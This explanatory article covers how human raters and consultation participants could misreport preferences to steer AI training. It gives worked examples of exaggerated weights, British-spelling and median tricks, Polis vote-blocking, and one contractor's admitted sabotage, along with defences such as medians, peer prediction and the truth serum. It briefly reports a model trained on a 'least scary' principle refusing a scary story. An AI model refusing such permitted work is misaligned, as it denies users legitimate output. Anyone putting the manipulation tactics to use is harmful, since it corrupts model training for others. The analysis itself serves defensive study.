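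These conditions are hard to meet. Raters often waver, and users ask questions that never came up in training. RLHF also pushes a language model towards high-scoring replies, although the penalty for straying from the original model limits this. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of choices a model will face may not be known in advance. Still, their result means that a rater who lies about every rival to a favourite reply could easily end up with a model that is worse by the rater's own standards.

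### One rater against ten

The Borda result depends on which option each person prefers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) also consider how strong each preference is, which a dishonest respondent can exaggerate.

In their model, each reply has a set of features, such as brevity and warmth, and each rater gives every feature a weight. A reply's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that rater's weight for it. Each rater compares a fixed set of pairs of replies, choosing one from each pair with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater answers every comparison as someone with different weights would. Repeating questions won't expose this, because the rater uses the same false weights throughout.

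A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain in this way, whatever the others do. Write θ for rater i's real weights, θ̃ for any false ones, and J for how much the finished model is worth to rater i, judged by the real weights. The requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\theta_i,\ \text{others' answers})\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\tilde\theta_i,\ \text{others' answers})\right]$$

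for every rater, every set of false weights and every possible set of answers from the others. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the chance element in the rater's choices, so a rater may sometimes get a better result from a lucky misclick without breaking the rule.

#### Pretending to dislike a compromise

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two methods designed for people with different tastes fail this test. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights separately and looks for the behaviour with the highest total value, using cautious estimates. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. A balanced reply scores 0.5 on both features, while a curt reply scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the balanced reply wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for the curt one.

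Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1. The balanced reply appears to be worth nothing to this rater, so its total falls to 0.5 and the curt reply wins. The liar's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. In a similar example, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximize the benefit to the worst-off rater. The liar appears to be the worst off under the balanced reply, so the method switches to the curt one.

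#### A preference about something nobody values

A liar can do much more damage by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The following example illustrates Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof. Ten raters care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about brevity, each with a weight of 1. No weight can be above 10, and nobody cares whether a reply uses British spelling.

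| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | British spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, the accurate reply has a total value of 9.9 and the inaccurate one only 0.1. The eleventh rater can't make the inaccurate reply win by exaggerating their real preference for brevity, since even a weight of 10 would add only 1 point. But if they claim to care only about British spelling, with a weight of 10, the inaccurate reply appears to be worth 9.95 and wins. The real total falls from 9.9 to 0.1, and the liar gains only 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the liar's real benefit smaller still to show that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the value the group could have had.

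This is a worst case. The ten honest raters feel only a tenth as strongly as the rules allow. If their weights were 2 instead of 1, the accurate reply would total 19.8 and the lie would fail. The liar also has to know that the reply they want contains an irrelevant feature.

A strong preference is also hard to fake with a limited number of clicks. In the Bradley–Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. An honest rater with a weight of 1 would pick the accurate reply over the inaccurate one about 73% of the time. The liar, with a claimed weight of 10, would pick the reply with British spelling all but once in about 21,000 comparisons. After only 50 comparisons, a weight of 5 would usually have produced the same clicks as a weight of 10, and a weight of 5 isn't enough for the lie to work. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume unlimited data, which removes this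 difficulty.

They also prove the damage only for Pessimistic Social Welfare. If a developer pooled the clicks from the eleven raters on this pair, the liar would supply one eleventh of them, however strong a preference they claimed, and the accurate reply would still get about 66%. Pooling limits the effect of one person's exaggeration, but larger groups can still use the Borda trick. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on medians to reduce the gain from lying, but any fully strategyproof method has drawbacks.

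### Evidence that people do this

None of these proofs involves real people, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many raters would misreport strategically. But experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know an algorithm will learn from it.

In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The first experiment's analysis included 213 people, 110 of whom had learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. The 110 rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the other 103 did, but responded to higher offers in about the same way.

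An AI trained on these choices would overestimate how much people insist on fairness when they aren't training an AI. Treiman and colleagues found the same shift in a second experiment, among people who were told that only others would meet the AI. Wanting better offers in the later session might explain the first group's choices, but the second group apparently cared how the AI would treat strangers.

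Participants gave up little money by rejecting offers. In the first experiment, they received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that the AI was learning from them. The picture may have made them feel watched, in which case some could have been trying to look fair rather than to steer the AI.

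*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reported a similar change in behaviour across five studies. According to a news release from WashU Arts & Sciences, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and people continued to seek fairer splits after learning that their choices no longer trained the AI. Someone who was only trying to influence the AI would have had no reason to continue. Taking part may have changed people's habits or their views about fairness, so an answer that differs from a person's usual behaviour isn't necessarily a calculated lie.

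People also adapt their behavior to what they believe an algorithm uses to learn their tastes. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and asked 750 people to use it. Participants first listened as they normally would on a service like Spotify. In a second session, they each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Participants who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who read that it mainly used listening time. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure.

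A listener who presses "like" more often may just be stating a real preference in the way the algorithm can best use. But nearly half of the participants said they try to influence recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignore content they enjoy so that they won't get too much of it. Cen and colleagues note that people do this even though a platform can't easily tell it from a real lack of interest.

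A music listener has much more reason to give misleading feedback than a rater does. The listener's clicks carry all the weight in shaping their own recommendations, and they soon hear the result. A rater's clicks are combined with those of many others, and the finished model may not appear for months. The experiment supports the idea that people will mislead when it clearly benefits them, but it gives little evidence of how often raters expect such a benefit.

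#### A contractor who chose the worst outputs

There is little evidence from people who train AI for a living. The contractor who told Cox of purposely choosing the worst outputs wanted to sabotage the models. This person felt guilty about the job at first and said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". They don't seem to have wanted the models to adopt any particular view, so this single anonymous account is evidence of sabotage, not of strategic answering.

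The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating outputs too. That is probably right if the others are honest. Suppose 73% of honest raters would choose the better of two replies. If one rater in 300 always chooses the worse one, the better reply's share of the ratings falls to 72.8%. On a team of 40, about the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, it would fall to 71.2%. A saboteur who rates most of the examples on a specialised topic could do more harm.

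Hidden questions with known answers should catch a rater who often picks the worst output, but they are much less likely to catch a strategic rater, who can answer every factual question correctly and lie only about matters of taste. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that strategic answers are rare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

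A developer could measure the problem by adapting the music experiment. It would tell one random group of respondents that it will adopt the average answer, and another that it will adopt the median. The two groups should have the same real views on average, so if the first group gives more extreme answers, at least some of its members are probably exaggerating.

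## Rules that reward honest answers, and their costs

A developer can discourage strategic answers by combining everyone's answers in a way that makes lying useless, or by paying people more when they answer honestly. For questions answered with a single number, taking the median often works. For harder questions, the developer has to use rules that leave out much of what people want, or payments that may not matter to someone determined to change the AI.

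### Taking the median

The five people in the earlier example wanted an AI bookkeeper to have strictness levels of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The median, or middle answer, stays at 50 no matter how much the person who wants 80 exaggerates. That person can change the median only by answering below 50, which moves it further from 80.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, all strategyproof rules work like a menu. The other people's answers determine which results one person can get, and an honest answer gets that person the best of them. Under the median, the person who wants 80 can move the result anywhere from 40 to 50, and an honest answer gets 50. Under the mean, the same person can move it anywhere from 34 to 54, but an honest answer gets only 50. The median also prevents a group from making all of its members better off by agreeing on false answers, a result that goes back to the economist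 Hervé Moulin in 1980.

This works only if everyone answers on a single scale, has one favourite point on it, and likes a result less the further it is from that point. Suppose the fifth person thinks an AI should report everything or nothing, because half-measures give a false sense of security. An honest answer of 100 leads to a median of 50, which this person considers the worst possible result. Answering 0 lowers the median to 40, which is slightly better for them.

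The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose three people want a level of 20 and lose 1 unit of wellbeing for each point above it. Two former fraud victims want 60 and lose 10 units for each point below it. The median is 20, at which the victims lose 800 units in total, whereas at 60 the other three would lose only 120. The developer can't solve this by asking people how much they care, because everyone would then have a reason to exaggerate.

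### The price of a strategyproof rule

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the median's success with numbers can't be extended to every kind of question. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when people may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and the rule doesn't involve chance. The only strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's answer affects the result. The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two options. It also doesn't apply to the median, because people with one favourite point on a scale can't rank the options in just any order.

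Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to work out how much a strategyproof version of RLHF can lose. They treat each possible reply as a candidate in an election. Each rater gets a value of 1 from their favourite reply, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Suppose there are eleven raters, and the dictator's favourite is the reply that the other ten like least. Suppose also that those ten share a favourite, which is the dictator's second choice. Choosing the dictator's favourite gives the group a total value of about 1, while choosing the reply the other ten prefer would give it almost 11.

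Choosing the dictator at random is fairer but can be just as wasteful. Suppose the eleven raters all have different favourites but share a second choice. The winner of the draw gets a reply worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, though the shared second choice would again have been worth almost 11 in total. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options. Choosing between two fixed options rarely helps when there are many possible replies, because the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of the two.

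In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters can achieve only 1/k of the best total value, or 2.5% with 40 raters. The loss would be far smaller if the raters mostly agreed.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that each rater's value for a reply is a weighted sum of its features. Their rules count only which reply each rater prefers in each pair the finished model might choose between, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they prefer a reply. One of these rules draws a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would. A single trained model can give every rater the same average benefit as this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

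The lottery can also lose almost all of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, for example when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the lottery on preferences estimated from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies. It lost only a limited part of the best possible total in each. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model replies would have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A developer could guarantee everyone a minimum benefit, but a rater could then exaggerate how badly a reply serves them, as the liar did with MaxMin-RLHF.

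### A compromise based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves raters only a small gain from lying. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, or maximum likelihood estimates, and it has four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, to estimate how much weight that rater gives to each feature of a reply.
2. Find the range of weights that would plausibly explain each rater's choices. The range narrows as the rater makes more comparisons.
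3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Since each rater's weights are uncertain, this produces a range of possible medians.
4. Score every policy, or way the model could behave, using the possible medians that make it look worst. Choose the policy with the highest of these worst-case scores.

Taking the median keeps the previous section's lie about British spelling from changing the result. Only the liar claims to care about spelling, so the median weight on spelling is 0 and the accurate reply wins.

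The caution in the last step matters when the developer has few comparisons. Suppose the median weight is between 0.8 and 1.2 for accuracy and between 0.2 and 2 for warmth. If the developer used the midpoints of these ranges, a reply with one unit of warmth would score 1.1 and a reply with one unit of accuracy would score 1. The method instead compares their worst-case scores, which are 0.2 and 0.8, and chooses the accurate reply.

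If the method knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. In practice, estimation errors can turn a positive median weight negative, which sometimes makes a lie useful. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the limits are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{average loss per rater} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

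These expressions leave out constants, logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average but also increases the estimation error. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves √(d/k), but each rater must then make 16 times as many comparisons to keep k√(d/n) from growing.

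#### Features that trade off

The guarantees require that the model can vary every feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one, so claiming a weight of 10 instead of 1 makes no difference.

Real replies involve trade-offs, and the median can then fail. Suppose three raters have these weights, and the model must choose between a brief reply and a complete one:

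| | Brevity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The complete reply wins under the median weights, although two of the three raters prefer the brief one. If Rater 1 claims to give completeness a weight of 0, the median weight for completeness falls to 1 and the brief reply wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that a known list of features explains every rater's preferences, and they leave non-linear reward functions to future work. The last layer of a large reward model typically has thousands of features, and training changes them. InstructGPT's 40 contractors ranked replies to about 800 prompts each, which gives about 5,000 comparisons per person if every ranking covered four replies. With 40 raters, 4,000 features and 5,000 comparisons per rater, k√(d/n) would be about 36, far too large for the guarantee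 to be useful.

Developers could instead train the combining rule, as some researchers do for auctions. During training, a program searches for the lie that would gain a person the most, and the rule is penalized according to the size of that gain. But An and Du warn that the search can miss better lies, so a rule that looks safe in training may still fail against someone who tries harder to find them.

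### Paying for correct answers

Changing the rule doesn't make anyone read more carefully, but payment might. The simplest approach is to pay a bonus for correct answers to hidden test questions.

Because hidden test questions are rare, each correct answer to one must earn a large bonus. Suppose a rater has 200 comparisons, ten of which are tests, and reading them all properly takes about ten hours longer than clicking at random, which is worth $150 at $15 an hour. A careful rater gets nine tests right on average and a random clicker gets five, so the bonus must be at least $37.50 per correct answer to make reading worthwhile. At that rate, the developer pays each careful rater an average of almost $340 in bonuses.

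A single bonus for getting at least eight tests right is much cheaper. If each careful answer has a 90% chance of being right, careful raters earn it 93% of the time and random clickers about 5% of the time. A bonus of about $172 is then enough, and costs the developer about $160 per careful rater on average. But 7% of careful raters work the extra ten hours and get no bonus.

On matters of opinion, the answer key may just record the developer's taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' answers as one way to validate raters' work, and notes that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. If a developer pays raters for agreeing with its staff on how blunt an AI should be, the raters have a reason to guess what the staff think.

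### Paying by comparison with other raters

When there is no answer key, a developer can use peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Simply paying for agreement doesn't work well. If 80% of raters like long replies, someone who prefers short ones will match a random colleague 20% of the time by being honest and 80% of the time by lying. Raters could also arrange to always click the left-hand reply and collect the full bonus without reading anything.

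Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, add a penalty to the bonus. They assume that if reply A is better than reply B, people will prefer a third reply, C, to B more often than they prefer C to A. Roughly, a rater who says A is better than B gets a bonus if one colleague preferred C to B, and pays an equal penalty if another preferred C to A.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores of A, C and B are 1, 0.5 and 0. C then beats B 62% of the time and A 38% of the time. On average, a rater earns 0.24 of a bonus by saying that A is better and loses the same amount by saying that B is better. If everyone clicks the left-hand reply and the software places replies at random, the bonuses and penalties cancel out. Chen and colleagues prove that raters earn more when they are all honest than under any other stable strategy that they all share.

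But the proof assumes that raters act only on their private opinion of the replies, although they can all also see which reply is longer. If all raters pick the longer one, they get the full bonus without a penalty whenever C's length is between those of A and B, and break even otherwise. With random lengths, C is in between a third of the time, so these raters earn an average of 0.33, more than honest raters do in this example. A rater who knows that most people prefer B also has a reason to say B, whatever their own opinion.

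Peer prediction has another weakness if the developer pays a bonus only above a certain score. Suppose an honest answer always scores 10, while a lie is equally likely to score 0 or 18. A lie averages only 9, but it is the only way to reach a cutoff of 15. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing method naturally guarantees honesty under such pay schemes without strong assumptions. They designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

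Many peer prediction methods also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differences in their starting beliefs, but a developer with only a dozen specialists can't rely on this result.

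### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a payment method for questions with no right answer, called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what percentage of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score of an answer} = \ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

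Suppose a developer asks whether an AI bookkeeper should be free to call the police without asking anyone, and 30% of people say yes. Those who say yes predict that 40% of people will say yes, while those who say no predict only 15%.

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20.1% | +0.40 |
| No | 70% | 76.6% | −0.09 |

In this example the minority answer scores higher, so people don't have to side with the majority to score well. Those who said no still had good reason to be honest. They expected 15% to say yes and knew that people who said yes would predict a higher figure, so they expected "yes" to be less common than the average prediction and "no" to be more common. People who said yes could reason the same way in reverse. The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think.

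Prelec's proof requires a large sample and respondents who share the same starting beliefs and update them perfectly. Weaver and Prelec doubted that real respondents would meet these conditions, so in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013) they tested whether the method worked anyway. They asked people which names, terms and products they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so a claim to recognise one was almost always false.

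In the first experiment, 133 people took the test in a laboratory. In the groups with the truth serum, the highest-scoring third of participants received $25 each, while in the other groups a random third did. Some participants also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 people took a similar test online. Payments for each item were based directly on the scores, and each claim to recognise an item earned 25 cents.

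| Incentive | Invented items recognised, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 24% |
| Pay per claim | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and pay per claim | 14% | 16% |

Participants with the truth serum recognised about as many real items as participants with no incentive did, so they weren't just denying everything. They also spent longer on the questionnaire in the first experiment, which suggests that they improved partly because they took more care.

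The researchers had told these participants that honesty would pay, and this promise alone might have made them more honest. In a third experiment, 27 people received payments based on the scores but no explanation. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, but still claimed to recognise 19% of them overall, so the explanation probably helps.

The scores depend on other people being honest. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people in the first experiment whom they had paid only to exaggerate. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored +0.23 on average, against +0.08 for denying it, because so many people made false claims that these were more common than the group predicted. If enough respondents lie about the AI bookkeeper, the truth serum could likewise score lies higher than honest answers.

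The method can't correct sincere mistakes either. In the second experiment, more than half of the truth serum group still said they recognised "interjunction", a made-up linguistic term, probably because it sounds like "interjection".

### Giving accurate raters more influence

Instead of money, a developer can offer raters more influence over later results. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app that asks drivers how likely it is that a road is congested. The app combines their estimates and later learns from road sensors whether they were right. After each round t, it reduces a driver's weight w according to the size of the error:

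$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average of }(\text{reported probability} - \text{outcome})^2\right)$$

The outcome is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it was clear, and α controls how quickly weights fall.

Scoring answers by squared error makes honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a driver believes there is a 60% chance of congestion. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while exaggerating to 0.8 gives 0.28. A rule that assigns weight in steps can reward exaggeration instead. In Hao and Duan's example, a driver gets full weight for being within 0.2 of the outcome, half for being within 0.5 and none otherwise. The same driver then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

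Hao and Duan compare this with common alternatives. One method estimates the truth from the workers' own answers, which rewards siding with the majority. Hedge reduces workers' weights exponentially, which can reward exaggeration. Taking the median encourages honesty but never identifies which workers are reliable, so errors can continue even if one worker is always right.

Under their own rule, the total extra error over T rounds, compared with always trusting the best of N workers, is at most

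$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With five workers, this is about 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, the most accurate worker's chance of being chosen reached almost 80% after 2,500 rounds.

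They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were busy. Over 20 rounds, their method beat all five alternatives on the share of test questions that the original model got wrong and the tuned model got right. This measure doesn't subtract questions that only the tuned model got wrong, so it may overstate the improvement.

The method tolerates occasional mistakes in the answers that arrive later, but it can't do without them, so it doesn't suit oversight questions.

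*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to judge users without an answer key. Users see replies from two models, one known to be better, and those who prefer the better model's replies are given more weight. This could filter out random clicks, but it also penalises someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style. A strategic user could gain weight by choosing the better model's reply whenever the topic didn't matter to them.

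### Payment against a wish to steer

Careless raters want to save time, so a developer can get more effort from them by paying for that time. Someone who wants to steer the model wants a particular result, which may be worth more to them than any bonus. Weaver and Prelec's experiments included a reason to lie, but it was also money, and they deliberately made it smaller than the reward for honesty. In the first experiment, participants with both incentives could have gained $4.17 by claiming to recognise every item, while the expected prize for honesty was $8.33. The experiment doesn't show what happens when lying is worth more than honesty.

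Suppose a developer holds a small public consultation on whether AI bookkeepers must notify outside auditors. One auditor who takes part would personally make an extra $50,000 through their firm if the decision is yes, and one false answer has a 1% chance of tipping it. Lying is then worth $500 to the auditor on average. The developer doesn't know who has such an interest, so it would have to offer everyone an honesty bonus of more than $500. With thousands of raters, each answer is less likely to tip the decision, so a small bonus could outweigh a mild preference. But someone who thinks the AI's behaviour will affect millions of people may not care about the bonus.

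A strategic rater can also lie selectively. If a $150 bonus is spread evenly over 200 comparisons, a rater who forfeits it on the five they care about loses only $3.75. Under Hao and Duan's rule, a rater could answer accurately for months to build up influence, then use it on a question whose answer nobody can check. Their proof assumes that workers want influence or pay for its own sake and have no preference about what the model does.

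The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment rule from economics, targets steering directly by charging people for the loss their answers impose on everyone else. In the British spelling example, the liar would have to pay 9.9 for a gain of 0.1. Several researchers have adapted such charges to AI training. But raters would have to state their preferences as sums of money instead of just clicking on the better reply, and someone who earns $15 an hour is unlikely to accept a job that could charge them money. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical, so they looked for a method without payments.

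## Public consultations on how AI should behave

In a public consultation, people help write the rules behind all of a model's replies, whereas paid raters judge replies one at a time. Otherwise, developers write these rules alone. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) points out that the company's own staff had chosen the values in Claude's constitution. In a policy memo on the same project, Anthropic argues that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) goes further and lists human control over how AI behaviour is shaped among its highest principles.

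Both companies have tried asking the public how AI should behave. Careless respondents, organised groups or the company itself can distort the result at each of the many steps between recruiting people and changing a model.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

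For the project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited people to match the adult population on age, gender, income and region. It accepted only those who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had also read news about it. In pilots without this filter, confused participants submitted garbled or off-topic text. Huang, Liao and colleagues assume that the filter didn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But the filter was stricter than that, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI. They are less likely to give non-attitudes, but they may also want different things from a chatbot than other people do.

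Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements asking for things the model couldn't do. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. Public opinion on that statement would now be useful to a company with an AI bookkeeper.

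The organisers also supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word in the final text, including five of the seven from Anthropic's constitution. This suggests that the examples influenced the result, though Huang and colleagues think they probably made no material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. People may well have agreed sincerely that an AI shouldn't endorse torture, but Anthropic had supplied that sentence. The reused examples also account for some of the roughly 50% overlap that Huang and colleagues found between the public's constitution and the company's.

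The researchers kept the statements with the broadest agreement, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles. During training, another AI model compared pairs of replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle.

Anthropic trained two research models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. The models scored about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answer on the moon landings also explained why they were real, whereas the other model's answer took no position.

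People who supported the principle "Choose the response that is least scary" probably wanted to prevent menacing chatbots, but it also led the public's model to refuse a request for a very scary story about death. The participants had voted on abstract statements without seeing how a model would apply them.

### How Polis measures agreement

A simple majority vote would let a large group impose its views on a smaller one. Polis therefore looks for statements that people with different outlooks all support. It places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that those who vote alike are close together, and an algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. The score for a statement s, called group-aware consensus, is the product of the estimated share of each group g that agrees with it:

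$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is 0, even if everyone in the other group does.

The 2023 participants fell into two groups of 708 and 386 people, counted before the researchers removed invalid participants. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. This put the cutoff score at about 0.723.

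#### Blocking a statement

A small organised group can block a popular statement under this rule. The 38,252 votes average about 140 for each of the 275 statements. Suppose a statement gets 90 votes from the larger group and 50 from the smaller one, 90% of each group agree, and seven opponents then join in.

| What the seven opponents do | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Score | Result |
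|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Included |
| Vote as members of the larger group | 84% | 90% | 0.75 | Included |
| Vote as members of the smaller group | 90% | 79% | 0.71 | Blocked |
| Form a third group | 90% | 90% | 0 | Blocked |

In the third row, 86% of all voters still support the statement. The opponents don't have to vote against it, because a "pass" lowers the share who agree just as much.

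This would be harder in practice, because the seven would have to vote like members of the smaller group on most other statements to be counted in it. They would also be unlikely to form a group of their own among a thousand people. Polis decides which statements each person sees, so the seven could be sure of all voting on a particular statement only if they voted on all 275. The average participant voted on about one statement in seven, and at that rate it would take around 50 people to cast seven votes on a particular statement.

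Forcing a statement into the constitution is much harder than keeping one out. If only half of each group agreed with a statement, its supporters would need more than 300 extra votes to lift it over the cutoff. The rule protects a constitution from extreme additions, but it favours statements that nobody could object to. Under the public's constitution, an AI should choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" and is "most acceptable". The constitution includes no statement on whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, because the groups disagreed. The developer has to decide questions like this, where public input would matter most.

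Adding many new statements to Polis could make blocking easier. If 50 people each added five plausible statements that survived moderation, the total would rise from 275 to 525, and the original votes would average about 73 per statement. Each hostile vote would then count for almost twice as much.

The limit of 95 ideas also creates a reason to vote strategically. Someone who wants a privacy rule in the constitution can improve its chances by voting against popular rules on other subjects. Participants in 2023 couldn't have planned this because the researchers chose the cutoff after the vote, but people in a second round could.

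### From rankings to OpenAI's rules

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked chatbot responses rather than proposing rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person read between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices.

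Concrete cases like these leave less room for misunderstanding than the phrase "least scary", and participants could not flood the process with new topics. But OpenAI chose all the requests and generated all the responses, so a participant who cared about AI bookkeepers could comment on them only if OpenAI had asked about them.

An organiser can influence the result even with an open question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes an earlier exercise, in June 2023, in which 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence that mentioned AI safety and then broke off at "I want to make sure..." Concerns about overbearing regulation came last. That may be what Americans thought, but the wording may also have lowered the ranking, because "we don't regulate too much" doesn't follow naturally from a mention of safety.

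#### Removing bad answers

After ranking the responses to a request, OpenAI's participants rated six ready-made criteria, each describing something a response might do, on a scale from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI later used language models to remove criteria that showed someone hadn't followed the instructions, such as "Yes" or "+1", and ones that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria remained.

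This filter catches careless answers, but a strategic participant can write a clear and relevant criterion and exaggerate its importance. Hitzig and colleagues published one way to score a model's responses against the criteria, in which each criterion counts for

$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of people who rated it}}$$

One participant can have as much influence on the score as 16 others together. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, it counts for 5 × 2, or 10. Only the participant who writes a new criterion rates it, so if that person gives it a 10, it counts for 10 × 1, which is also 10. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as an experimental research tool and warn against treating it as a measure of quality.

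They also produced a shorter list that keeps, for each request, up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. Exaggerated ratings can help a criterion get onto this list too, because only about 17 people rated each criterion on average. If three of them raise their ratings from 4 to 10, the criterion's average rises by about one point.

#### Deciding what to change

OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only an indirect measure of support for the Spec, because participants never read it. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking depends on which model interprets the rules, and that earlier training on human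 preferences had probably influenced GPT-5 Thinking.

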